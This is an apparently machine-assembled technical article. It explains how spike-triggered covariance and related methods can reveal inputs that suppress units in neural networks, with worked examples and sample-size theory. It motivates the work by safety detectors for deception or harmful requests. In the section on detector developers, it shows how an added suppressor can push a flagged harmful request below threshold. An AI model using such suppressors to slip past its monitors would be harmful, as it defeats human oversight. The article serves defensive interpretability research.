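# Finding the inputs that suppress a neural network feature with spike-triggered covariance and related methods

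## What it means for an input to suppress a feature

Spike-triggered covariance is a statistical method from neurophysiology for finding which properties of a stimulus change a neuron's response. An experimenter shows the neuron many random stimuli, picks out the ones that came just before a spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron emits), and compares their spread with the spread of all the stimuli shown. A property whose spread differs between the two sets affects the response. The method can find stimuli that make the neuron fire more or less.

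Artificial neural networks also consist of components that respond to some inputs and not to others. Researchers usually describe a component by the inputs that raise its response, and pay much less attention to those that lower it. But developers use some components to detect deception or harmful requests, and a low response at the wrong moment can mean missing one. Whether the physiologists' methods can help depends partly on what counts as lowering a response, because several different kinds of input leave a component at zero.

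### Units, features and filters

A *unit* is one neuron, one channel of an image network, or anything else whose response to an input is a single number. The input is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For an image network, these are pixel brightnesses, and for a language model, they are the numbers the model converts each word into. The unit is a function that takes this list and returns the response.

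A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the network's activations (the responses of many units taken together), responds to. Units and features need not match one to one. Much current work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) describes as the view that a language model holds each concept as a direction in its activations, and that the directions present at any moment add up. Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the activations as a very long list of entries, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Single neurons may serve nearly as well, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a language model give as sparse a description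 as sparse autoencoders do. The unit under study can be either a neuron or a latent.

Physiologists often describe a unit with the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, or LNP, which Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, set out in three stages. The linear stage applies one or more filters. A filter is a list of weights as long as the input: multiply each input number by its weight, add up the products, and the sum measures how much of the filter's pattern the input contains. The nonlinear stage combines the filter outputs into a firing rate,

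r = N(k₁·s, k₂·s, …, kₘ·s),

where s is the recent stimulus, k₁ to kₘ are the filters and N is any fixed function. In the Poisson stage the neuron emits spikes at random at that rate, so the same stimulus may give three spikes on one showing and five on the next.

The Poisson stage assumes that spiking depends on the recent stimulus and not on when the neuron last fired. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) call this assumption critical in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*. Real neurons violate it because they cannot fire again for a moment after each spike, and the analysis can mistake that pause for a suppressive filter. An artificial unit has no spikes and usually no noise, so the model doesn't need the Poisson stage and this problem doesn't arise. The model still assumes that a handful of filters is enough to describe the unit's response. That is often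 a fair approximation for a neuron near the eye, but it can't be taken for granted for a unit twenty layers into a network.

### Four ways to get no response

Take a unit whose input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄. It computes

z = (3x₁ − x₂²) / (1 + x₃²)

and responds with r = z when z is positive and r = 0 otherwise. Each filter here picks out a single number. In a realistic unit each would blend hundreds of pixels, but the arithmetic would be the same. Cutting off everything below zero is *rectification*, and the function that does it in artificial networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Neurons rectify too, since no neuron fires a negative number of spikes.

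The driving direction is x₁, and increasing it to 2 gives a response of 6. The table shows four changes of equal size from an input of all zeros. The last column is for a slightly different unit, with 10 added to the numerator.

| Change to the input | z | r | r when x₁ starts at 2 | r with the constant of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Set x₄ to 2 (unrelated) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
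| Lower x₁ by 2 (opposite) | −6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Set x₂ to 2 (subtractive) | −4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Set x₃ to 2 (divisive) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

Of the four changes, only x₄ is unrelated to the unit, but someone who saw only the column headed r would conclude that all four are.

Lowering x₁ moves the input in the direction opposite to the driving filter, as when a photographic negative replaces the picture a neuron prefers. This needs no second filter. Many cases that look like two competing influences also need only one filter. If the top of the fraction were 3x₁ − x₂, the unit would have one filter with weights 3 and −1. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) make this point in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* about cells in the visual cortex that respond to light in one strip and to darkness in the strips beside it. The analysis includes the "inhibitory" strips in the driving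 filter as negative weights, so no separate suppressive filter appears.

For a second filter to subtract, the unit must therefore apply a nonlinear function to that filter's output before combining it with the first filter's. In the example, the unit squares x₂, so 2 and −2 both subtract 4.

Division behaves differently. Setting x₃ to 2 divides the numerator by five, which has no effect when the numerator is zero. When x₁ is raised to 4, the undisturbed response is 12. The subtractive input reduces it to 8, and the divisive input reduces it to 2.4. As the drive grows, the share of the response removed by subtraction shrinks toward zero, while division keeps removing the same share.

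One unit can do both. Rust and colleagues fitted neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys with the formula

R = α + (βEⁿ − δSⁿ) / (γEⁿ + εSⁿ + 1),

in which E pools the outputs of the driving filters and S those of the suppressive ones. S appears above the line as a subtraction and below it as a divisor. So does E, in its way, and that is a reason to hold the labels loosely. Schwartz and colleagues warn that a single filter can be both excitatory and suppressive, for instance by raising the top of such a fraction and the bottom as well, and that the analysis will then give it only one label.

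### Rectification and the baseline

The −6 and −4 in the table become zero when the unit rectifies them, because its output cannot go below zero. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that explain a neuron from its output after a ReLU, because active inhibition and a concept that merely fails to activate the neuron both give zero. The paper's method uses the value before the activation function, which is z in the example.

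Reading z distinguishes the opposite and subtractive inputs from the unrelated one, but not the divisive input, whose z is also 0. When x₁ is −2, setting x₃ to 2 raises z from −6 to −1.2, so a search for the lowest z would avoid the divisive input. Detecting division requires another input that already makes the feature respond.

That response is the *baseline*, the level from which an investigator measures suppression. In the last column of the table the constant of 10 supplies it, and all four inputs come apart without any driver. Some neurons have such a constant of their own because they fire steadily at a blank screen, and Rust and colleagues took the response to a uniform grey screen as their baseline. Simoncelli and colleagues built one into a model neuron with the rate

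g = r · (1 + (k₁·s)²) / (1 + (k₁·s)²/2 + (k₂·s)²).

A blank stimulus gives the rate r, and a stimulus with k₂·s = 2 and nothing else reduces it to r/5. A unit that is silent at rest has no baseline rate to reduce, so the experimenter has to create one by presenting a driver together with the suspected suppressor, as in the table's fourth column.

The choice of baseline also affects what people call suppression. Bolik and colleagues gave language models short sentences naming an object and then added adjectives, so that "shovel" became "yellow shovel". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active on the bare noun became inactive. Among those that had also been active in earlier layers, about 80% had a value near zero at the noun before rectification, and few were clearly negative. The researchers interpreted this as removal rather than suppression. But if the bare noun is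 the baseline, this is suppression in the sense of x₂ and x₃ above, because the adjective lowered the latent's response while the noun stayed in place. A near-zero value rules out a strong push below zero, but not a divisor, which brings z towards zero and never past it.

A network may also still detect a feature when its output for that feature is zero. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied small networks that compress sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Two of the features, A and B, lay in opposite directions on one axis, so A lowered the score for B. The researchers trained B's output down until it was almost always zero, then measured how often an input containing B got a higher output than an input without it, where 0.5 is chance. The average across 100 networks was 0.505. It rose to 0.815 when they restored only the constant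 added to B's score before the ReLU, because the score had still been rising with B, but below the ReLU's cut-off.

The recovery was partial, with the restored output catching 35.5% of inputs containing B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It also depended on holding the compression stage fixed. When that stage trained at full speed too, restoring the constant did nothing. Using the absolute value of the score gave 0.159, far worse than guessing, because A pushed the score further below zero than B did. Treating a strongly negative value as a sign of interest therefore confuses a suppressor with a driver.

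### What a list of top examples leaves out

Researchers usually find out what a unit responds to by running many inputs through the network and looking at the ones with the highest responses. For the example unit, those inputs have a large x₁, values of x₂ and x₃ close to zero, and any value of x₄. A person reading the list will spot x₁, but the absence of x₂ and x₃ is much harder to notice because many other things are absent too, most of them irrelevant or just rare.

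Hesse and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel partly by the absence of spaniel features, which they call an encoded absence. The images that most activate the setter unit will be setters, no matter how many are listed.

Comparing the high-response inputs with those not on the list could reveal the suppressor. Across all inputs, x₂ varies widely, but among the high-response inputs it hardly varies, while x₄ varies equally in both sets. Covariance analysis relies on this difference in variance.

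### Directions, subspaces and a squeezed cloud

Thousands of random inputs, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, form a round cloud when plotted with x₂ and x₄ as the axes. We can weight each point by the response it produces in the unit with the constant of 10, leaving x₁ and x₃ at zero. The weight falls as x₂ moves away from zero in either direction, but it doesn't change with x₄. The weighted cloud is an ellipse, with a variance of about 0.78 along x₂ and still 1 along x₄. Schwartz and colleagues draw the same picture for a model neuron, where the short axis is the suppressive direction and the axis that kept its length has no effect on firing.

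An experimenter does not know x₂ and x₄ in advance. Suppose the experimenter controls two pixels, p and q, and x₂ happens to be proportional to their difference and x₄ to their sum. The ellipse then lies at 45 degrees to the pixel axes, and the covariance matrix, the small table that records how p and q vary separately and together, is

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| **q** | 0.11 | 0.89 |

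An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it does so. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (0.78, −0.78), which is the same direction at 0.78 times the length. Multiplying it by (1, 1) leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the ellipse, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them, so we can compute the suppressive direction "p minus q" from the pixel data without guessing it first.

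A *subspace* is the set of all points one can reach by combining given directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. In the example unit, x₂ and x₃ span a suppressive plane. Rust and colleagues stress that the data determine the subspace but not the individual filters inside it, because another set of filters spanning the same space can give an equivalent model. An eigenvector with a low eigenvalue therefore helps locate the suppressive subspace, but it may not be one of the unit's actual filters.

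### Why the developer of a detector would care

A *safety-relevant detector* is a unit that a developer uses to detect something such as deception or a harmful request. It may be a probe (a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations), a separate classifier applied to the conversation, or a single latent that seems to track what the developer wants to detect. The developer picks a threshold, and inputs that score above it go to a filter or a human reviewer. A missed detection is an input that should score above the threshold but doesn't.

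Suppose the example unit is such a detector, with a threshold of 3 and x₁ as the amount of harmful content. A request with x₁ = 2 scores 6, so the detector flags it. If the same request also has x₂ = 2, it scores 2 and gets through, although its harmful content has not changed. Harmful requests can also get through because they use a language or euphemism that doesn't activate the detector, and more varied training examples may fix that kind of miss. A suppressor is different because someone who discovers it can add it to many harmful requests, and a developer who knows only which examples scored highest won't know about it.

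Several kinds of evidence bear on whether developers could find such suppressors with the physiologists' methods. Mathematics can establish when an analysis of random inputs must recover the suppressive directions and when it will produce false ones. Recordings from neurons can show that the analysis works on real units whose wiring is unknown, but not that artificial units are built the same way. Noise experiments on artificial networks test the transfer directly, and the experimenter can check the result by inspecting the network. Methods that use weights and gradients (the rates at which a response changes with each input number) need less sampling or none, and may reveal how the suppression arises. Searches for the least activating input produce an example that a person can examine, but a single extreme input may reveal little about the ordinary ones that cause misses. For a detector,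 the decisive experiment is to add the predicted suppressor to inputs that the detector already flags and see whether the score falls below the threshold.

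## How covariance analysis finds suppressive directions

Spike-triggered covariance (STC) measures how the weighted cloud is squeezed and stretched, and the spike-triggered average (STA) measures how far its centre moves. Both are short computations, and when the inputs are normally distributed, an exact formula describes what they estimate. This is slightly different from suppression, and the difference matters most for the kind of unit used in artificial networks.

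### The procedure

1. Draw N random inputs x, each a list of D numbers, from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Record the unit's response r to each.
2. Compute the STA, a = Σ r x / Σ r.
3. Compute the STC matrix, C = Σ r (x − a)(x − a)ᵀ / Σ r. The product (x − a)(x − a)ᵀ is a D-by-D table that multiplies every entry of x − a by every other.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C.
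5. Compare each eigenvalue with 1, the variance of the inputs shown. A value above 1 marks a driving direction, a value below 1 a suppressive one, and a value near 1 a direction the unit ignores.
6. Test whether the outlying eigenvalues lie further from 1 than chance would put them.

For a neuron, r is the spike count, so an input counts once for every spike that followed it. For an artificial unit, r is the activation. The *triggered* inputs are the inputs weighted by r, and their variance along a direction is the triggered variance.

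Many physiologists add a step before the third step. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Spike-triggered characterization of excitatory and suppressive stimulus dimensions in monkey V1*, subtracted each stimulus's component along the STA to avoid unwanted interactions between the STA and covariance analyses. They therefore searched only the directions perpendicular to the STA. This precaution is sensible for many neurons, but it can remove a suppressive direction entirely.

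### A unit with an exact answer

Suppose a unit responds with

r = exp(x₁ + x₃²/4 − x₂²/2)

and ignores its other inputs. The density of the inputs along any one direction is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and weighting multiplies that density by the response. Because this response is a product of one factor per direction, we can take the directions one at a time.

Along x₂, the product is exp(−x₂²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2) = exp(−x₂²). A Gaussian's density is proportional to exp(−x²/(2v)), where v is the variance, so the variance here is 0.5. Along x₃, the exponents −x₃²/2 and x₃²/4 add up to −x₃²/4, which gives a variance of 2. Along x₁, the exponent −x₁²/2 + x₁ equals −(x₁ − 1)²/2 plus a constant, so the variance is still 1 but the centre moves to 1.

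| Direction | Mean of triggered inputs | Variance around that mean | Mean square, measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (driving, one-sided) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ (suppressive) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ (driving, two-sided) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Any other | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure labels x₂ and x₃ correctly, and the STA reveals x₁, which the variances do not. The last column uses the *uncentred* matrix, which omits the subtraction of a in step 3. In this matrix, x₁ looks just like x₃. That does little harm here because both directions raise the response.

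### What the variance measures

Write φ for the Gaussian density in one dimension. Its slope is φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so integrating by parts gives

E[x f(x)] = ∫ x f φ dx = −∫ f φ′ dx = ∫ f′ φ dx = E[f′(x)],

where E is the average over the inputs shown. This is Stein's identity. With D dimensions it reads E[xᵢ f] = E[∂f/∂xᵢ]. To get the covariance, apply it again with xⱼf in place of f:

E[xᵢxⱼ f] = E[∂(xⱼf)/∂xᵢ] = δᵢⱼ E[f] + E[xⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ] = δᵢⱼ E[f] + E[∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ],

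where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are equal and 0 otherwise. Collecting all the pairs into a matrix,

E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(x)].

The right-hand side is the *expected Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the inputs. *Features and dimensions*, by Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, derives the same result for Gaussian inputs with any correlations. The correlations blur the eigenvectors, and multiplying by the inverse of the input covariance removes the blur.

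Dividing the identity by the average response E[f] shows that the uncentred matrix is I plus the ratio of the expected Hessian to E[f]. Subtracting aaᵀ gives the centred matrix C. In the worked example, the second derivative along x₂ is (x₂² − 1)r. The triggered average of x₂² is 0.5, so the relative curvature is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the variance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as before.

Covariance analysis therefore measures average curvature. If the response bends downward along a direction, on average over the inputs shown, the triggered variance falls below 1. (For an artificial unit one can also estimate the curvature from derivatives, without weighting any inputs.)

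A further consequence is that the search has few places to look. If the response depends on only K directions, all its curvature lies in the space they span, and the D-by-D matrix can have at most K eigenvalues that differ from 1. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, in *What causes a neuron to spike?*, put the number at exactly K, but that is a little too strong. Consider

f = c − x₂² + x₂⁴/6,

with c at least 1.5 so that the response is never negative. The response drops to 1.5 below c when x₂ is ±1.73, climbs back to c at ±2.45 and exceeds it beyond. More than 98% of random inputs fall inside that range, so x₂ nearly always lowers the response. Yet the second derivative is −2 + 2x₂², and its average is zero. The STA is zero too, because the function is symmetric. Neither analysis would find x₂ with any amount of data.

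Whether x₂ appears as suppressive or driving depends on the noise level as well as the unit. With half the standard deviation, the average curvature is −1.5 and x₂ appears as suppressive, while with twice the standard deviation it is +6 and x₂ appears as driving. It is therefore worth running the analysis at several noise levels.

Stein's identity holds only for Gaussian inputs, and with other inputs covariance analysis can find the wrong directions. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) gives the example of inputs that lie on a ring. A unit that prefers large values of x₁ then automatically selects small values of x₂, so the variance along x₂ shrinks even though x₂ is irrelevant to the unit. *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* (Paninski, 2003) proves that for every non-Gaussian input distribution, there is some unit for which the covariance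 estimate stays wrong however much data the experimenter collects. For some smooth units and spherically symmetric input distributions, the estimated direction is even perpendicular to the true one. An experimenter who feeds noise to a network can meet the Gaussian condition exactly, but one who uses photographs or text needs one of the modified methods.

### A false suppressor

A plain ReLU unit, r = max(0, x₁), has one filter, which drives it, and nothing suppresses it. The triggered density along x₁ is proportional to x₁exp(−x₁²/2) for positive x₁ and zero otherwise. Its mean is √(π/2), about 1.25, and its mean square is 2, so its variance is 2 − π/2, or about 0.43. Directions orthogonal to x₁ have variance 1. Someone following steps 3 to 5 literally would therefore report the unit's own driving filter as a strong suppressive axis.

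The variance is small because the unit responds only to inputs on one side of zero, and these are less spread out than the full set of inputs. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall found the same effect in a simulated neuron that adds up its input current, with some leakage, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they analysed only spikes that followed a long silence, the neuron's driving filter appeared as a direction of *reduced* variance. The filter's output is always close to the threshold when the neuron fires, so it can hardly vary.

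The uncentred matrix gives the correct result for a ReLU. A ReLU is flat on one side of zero and has slope 1 on the other, so all its curvature is at the kink and is positive. The average curvature is the change in slope times the density of inputs at the kink, 1 × 0.399, and the average response is also 0.399. The mean square is therefore 1 + 0.399/0.399 = 2, which is on the driving side of 1.

The uncentred matrix can also make a driving filter look suppressive. Suppose the unit responds whenever x₁ is above −1, as a saturated unit roughly does. Its curvature is then mostly negative over the inputs that matter, and the mean square along x₁ is about 0.71. In both cases the false axis points along the STA, so a low-variance axis that lines up with the STA may not be suppressive.

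Projecting out the STA removes such a misleading axis. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that squares the output of its single filter if positive and discards it if negative. They showed it 50,000 stimuli of 48 numbers each and got 1,891 spikes. With the STA projected out, the remaining 47 eigenvalues scattered around 1 and their eigenvectors had no visible structure, which is correct because the neuron has no other filter.

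### A real suppressor that projection removes

Suppose instead that a unit adds one ReLU to a constant and subtracts another:

f = 2 + ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(v·x),

where w and v are perpendicular filters of length 1. Here v is a genuine suppressor. The response can go negative, though it does so for fewer than two inputs in a hundred, and Stein's identity holds either way.

The two ReLUs have equal averages, so the mean response is 2. Each contributes an average curvature of 0.399 along its own filter, with opposite signs, and the uncentred matrix is

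I + (0.399/2)(wwᵀ − vvᵀ).

Its eigenvalues are 1.20 along w, 0.80 along v and 1 everywhere else. Both filters come out, correctly labelled.

The STA is the average gradient divided by the average response. Each ReLU has slope 1 for half the inputs, so the STA is (w − v)/4. Projecting it out leaves one direction in the plane of w and v, namely w + v. Along that direction, the widening due to w and the narrowing due to v cancel exactly, so the variance is 1. The analyst would report a single filter, w − v, and no suppressive axis. That description wrongly implies that moving the input against v raises the response even when v·x is below zero, where it has no effect.

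The two ReLUs cancel exactly only when they are equally strong, but the results are hardly better when their strengths differ. If the driving ReLU is twice as strong, a weakened suppressive axis remains, about 27 degrees away from v. If the suppressive ReLU is twice as strong, the remaining axis has a variance above 1, so the analysis classifies it as driving.

Subtracting the STA's mean without projecting out its direction, as in step 3, partly solves the problem. The lowest eigenvalue is then 0.73, and its eigenvector is about 9 degrees from v. But this method also makes a plain ReLU look like a suppressor.

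Schwartz and colleagues write that the various ways of combining the STA and STC all arrive at the same subspace in practice, but for this unit they do not. *Characterizing neural gain control using spike-triggered covariance* (Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli, 2002) states an assumption that explains the difference. In its model, each suppressive filter acts through the size of its output, not its sign, and is perpendicular to the driving filter (or identical to it). Every input then has a mirror image that produces the same response and differs only in the sign of its components perpendicular to the driving filter. These components average out, so the STA lies along the driving filter, and projecting it out leaves the perpendicular suppressive filters intact. In the paper's simulation, which met these conditions, 36,980 spikes in a 324-dimensional space gave five eigenvalues clearly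 below the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned roughly the same space as the model's suppressive filters.

This assumption will often fail in a ReLU network, because an upstream unit with a negative outgoing weight suppresses on one side only, as v does. The example above is the simplest version of this arrangement, which is common in such networks. Physiologists designed the standard precaution for a different arrangement.

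An analyst can compute the matrix in both the uncentred and the projected form and treat any disagreement as a warning. In the example, v lies 45 degrees from the STA, which distinguishes it from the false axes of the single-filter units. Pillow and Simoncelli, in *Dimensionality reduction in neural models*, avoid choosing between the two forms by searching for the filters that carry the most information when the shift in the mean and the change in variance are counted together. With any method, the analyst can settle which label is right by moving an input along the axis it returns and watching the response.

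### What the silent trials add

It may seem wasteful to look for suppression among inputs that produced a response. Why not study the ones that produced none?

For a unit that only answers yes or no, the silent inputs contain the same information. Let p be the fraction of yes answers, M₁ the uncentred matrix of the inputs that got a yes, and M₀ that of the rest. Together they make up all the inputs shown, whose matrix is I:

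p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀ = I, and therefore M₀ − I = −(p / (1 − p)) (M₁ − I).

The covariance of the silent inputs has the same eigenvectors as the covariance of the flagged inputs. Its eigenvalues deviate from 1 in the opposite direction, because silent inputs spread out along a suppressor, and the deviations are all scaled by the same factor. If a detector flags 2% of random inputs and the flagged inputs have a variance of 0.5 along some suppressor, the unflagged inputs have a variance of about 1.01 along it. That deviation of 0.01 is much harder to measure than the deviation of 0.5 among the flagged inputs.

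A graded response is different. Weighting by r² or by whether r fell below some level gives a different matrix from weighting by r, because each measures the average curvature of a different function of the input. This can rescue a direction that the standard weights miss. For the unit c − x₂² + x₂⁴/6, whose average curvature is zero, take only the inputs that bring the response more than 1 below c. Their mean square along x₂ is about 2.4 instead of 1, so the suppressor stands out at once. (Its variance is high, not low, because this time the analyst has selected for low responses.)

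### How many samples the method needs

All of this assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, the eigenvalues scatter around 1 even if the unit's response doesn't depend on its input, and the analysis always picks out the directions whose eigenvalues happened to land farthest from 1. According to random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers, the noise eigenvalues from n triggered samples in D dimensions fill the range from (1 − √(D/n))² to (1 + √(D/n))².

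Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, worked out what happens when a few directions have a true variance s other than 1. ("Spiked" here refers to those few directions and has nothing to do with neurons.) A driving variance produces an eigenvalue outside the noise range only if s is above 1 + √(D/n). A suppressive variance does so only if s is below 1 − √(D/n), which rearranges to

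n > D / (1 − s)².

An eigenvalue that escapes the noise settles at s + (D/n)·s/(s − 1). One that fails to escape merges with the edge of the noise and can't be detected from the list of eigenvalues.

The worked example fits this theory exactly, because its triggered inputs are themselves Gaussian. With D = 100:

| | n = 10,000 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of noise eigenvalues | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.18 to 2.49 |
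| A driving variance must exceed | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| The true variance of 2 appears at | 2.02 | 2.67 |
| A suppressive variance must be below | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| The true variance of 0.5 appears at | 0.49 | lost in the noise |

With 300 samples, the analysis still finds the driving axis x₃ but not the suppressive axis x₂. A researcher with that data set would conclude that the unit has only driving inputs.

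The asymmetry is general. A strong enough driver shows up in a small sample because its variance has no upper limit, but even a perfect suppressor needs more samples than there are dimensions because its variance can't go below zero. Baik and Silverstein checked this by simulation with true variances of 0.1, 3 and 4. With 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, all three produced separate eigenvalues close to the predicted values. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the two large ones still did, but according to the theory the small one produces no separate eigenvalue.

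Samples needed rise steeply as the suppressor gets weaker. The last column is for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

| True suppressive variance | Triggered samples per dimension | D = 100 | D = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 400 | 12,288 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2,500 | 76,800 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10,000 | 307,200 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,720,000 |

Rust and colleagues' 2004 paper gives a rule of thumb of at least 100 spikes per dimension, which by this formula is enough to detect suppressors that narrow the cloud by more than 10%. A neuron may not fire often enough to reveal much weaker ones. An artificial network can process millions of noise inputs with little compute, so the method may find suppressors there that were too weak for physiologists to find in neurons.

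Being able to see an axis is not the same as knowing where it points. Paninski proved that with Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of dimensions, the error of the STA shrinks as √((D − 1)/n) divided by the shift in the mean. For the covariance estimate of a single direction with triggered variance s, the typical error in radians is about

(√s / |1 − s|) · √((D − 1)/n).

For D = 100 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 8 degrees for both s = 2 and s = 0.5. At n = 300 it gives about 47 degrees for both, although only the driving axis is then visible. Paninski warns that the theorem does not apply when the number of dimensions grows along with the data, which matters here. The corresponding formula from random matrix theory gives 45 degrees for the driving axis at n = 300, so even the visible axis is a poor estimate of the true one.

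These figures count independent triggered samples. When the weights are graded, a few strong responses can dominate the sums, and the effective number of samples is roughly (Σr)²/Σr². For a plain ReLU, that is about 32% of the inputs shown. The worked example is an extreme case because its mean squared response is infinite. In a simulation of it, a few inputs with large x₃ will dominate the sums unless the responses are capped.

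*Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli, 2025) directly analyzes weighted matrices of the form Σ T(r)xxᵀ, where T is a function the analyst chooses to turn each response into a weight. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, extended the analysis to weights that are themselves small matrices. They proved that for any bounded T there is again a sharp transition as the ratio of inputs to dimensions grows. Below the transition, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise eigenvalues, and above it, the eigenvalue separates from them and its eigenvector overlaps with the space the unit depends on. The theorem also applies to the smallest eigenvalue, because T may be negative and reversing its sign makes the smallest eigenvalue the largest.

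They also identified the weights that need the fewest inputs. Those weights depend on how the response varies within the relevant space, which neither a physiologist nor someone studying an artificial unit knows in advance. With an artificial unit, a researcher could estimate this variation from a first round of analysis and then choose better weights for a second.

### Telling real axes from noise

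The formula for the noise range is exact only for very large samples with equal weights, so experimenters measure the range instead. Schwartz and colleagues shift the whole spike train in time relative to the stimuli, which keeps the pattern of spikes but breaks its connection with the input. They repeat the shift and the analysis 1,000 times, recording the largest and smallest eigenvalues each time, to get a 95% interval for each. For an artificial unit, shuffling the responses among the inputs also breaks this connection.

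If the real extremes lie within their intervals, the analyst concludes that no axis is significant. If one lies outside, the analyst accepts the most extreme axis, projects it out of the inputs and repeats the test on what remains. The test has to be *nested* like this because the noise range depends on the number of dimensions left. In one simulated example, the test rejected the hypotheses of zero and two suppressive axes but not the hypothesis of four.

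A test of this kind controls false alarms, but it can still miss real axes. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* describes a simulated neuron with a single relevant feature, for which the nested test found no significant eigenvalue. But comparing the triggered variance along the true feature with the same measurement on random spike trains suggested that the data contained enough signal to detect the feature.

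Someone who already suspects a particular suppressor, perhaps from reading the inputs a detector missed, can confirm it with far less data than it would take to discover it. An eigenvalue test has to allow for chance variation in every direction, while a test of one direction chosen beforehand does not. In the example with D = 100 and n = 300, the suppressive axis with variance 0.5 could not be distinguished from chance variation among the eigenvalues. But if the unit ignores a fixed direction, the variance of 300 samples along it has a standard error of only about 0.08, so 0.5 lies six standard errors below the expected value of 1.

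## Methods for natural inputs and for separating the suppressive parts

Spike-triggered covariance needs Gaussian inputs, but some units hardly respond to Gaussian noise. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, note that white noise drives neurons in higher sensory areas less well than natural stimuli do. The same may be true of deep units in artificial networks. Covariance analysis also returns perpendicular axes, but a unit's actual filters can be at any angle to one another. Several methods fix one of these problems, and a few fix both.

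### Correlated inputs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Suppose pixels p and q each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a unit responds with r = exp(−p²/2), ignoring q. The triggered covariance matrix is

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **q** | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The variance of q has dropped from 1 to 0.68 because q is rarely large when p is small. Subtracting the covariance of the inputs leaves a single axis along (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees from the true axis.

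*Whitening* removes this error. The analyst transforms the inputs so that their components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, runs the analysis, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. Here, this amounts to multiplying (1, 0.8) by the inverse of the input covariance, which gives the correct answer, (1, 0).

Whitening divides by a number close to zero in directions where the inputs barely vary, which magnifies the noise. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* (Lochmann, Blanche and Butts, 2013) therefore kept only 600 of 6,144 dimensions when analysing responses to natural movies. The analysis could not have found a suppressive direction among the dimensions it dropped.

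### Inputs that whitening cannot repair

Photographs also vary in contrast from one patch to the next. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ describe one patch. In half of the images the patch has low contrast and each number has variance 0.2, while in the other half each has variance 1.8. Within each half, the numbers are independent and Gaussian. The average variance is 1 and the correlations are zero, so whitening would change nothing. But the combined distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance.

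Now take a unit with the response

r = exp(x₁²/4 − x₂²/16).

With unlimited data, the triggered variances are:

| Direction | Gaussian inputs | Inputs with varying contrast |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (driving) | 2.00 | 13.25 |
| x₂ (suppressive) | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| x₃ (no effect, same patch) | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| No effect, elsewhere in the image | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unit responds most strongly when x₁ is large, which happens mainly in high-contrast images, where x₂ and x₃ are also large. The analysis therefore classifies both x₂ and x₃ as driving directions, although x₂ suppresses the unit and x₃ has no effect on it.

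Sharpee and colleagues showed how large the error can be with real photographs. They simulated a neuron with a single filter and computed its spike-triggered average without sampling noise. After whitening, the overlap between the estimate and the true filter was only 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Whitening did recover the filter when the inputs were Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the photographs. The error occurs only when the inputs are non-Gaussian and the unit is nonlinear. For a purely linear unit, the whitened average is correct for any inputs.

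### Maximally informative dimensions

The method that Sharpee and colleagues proposed instead, *maximally informative dimensions* or MID, compares whole distributions rather than variances. For a candidate direction v, the analyst makes one histogram of y = v·x over all the inputs and another over the triggered inputs. The score is

I(v) = Σ P(y | spike) log₂ [P(y | spike) / P(y)],

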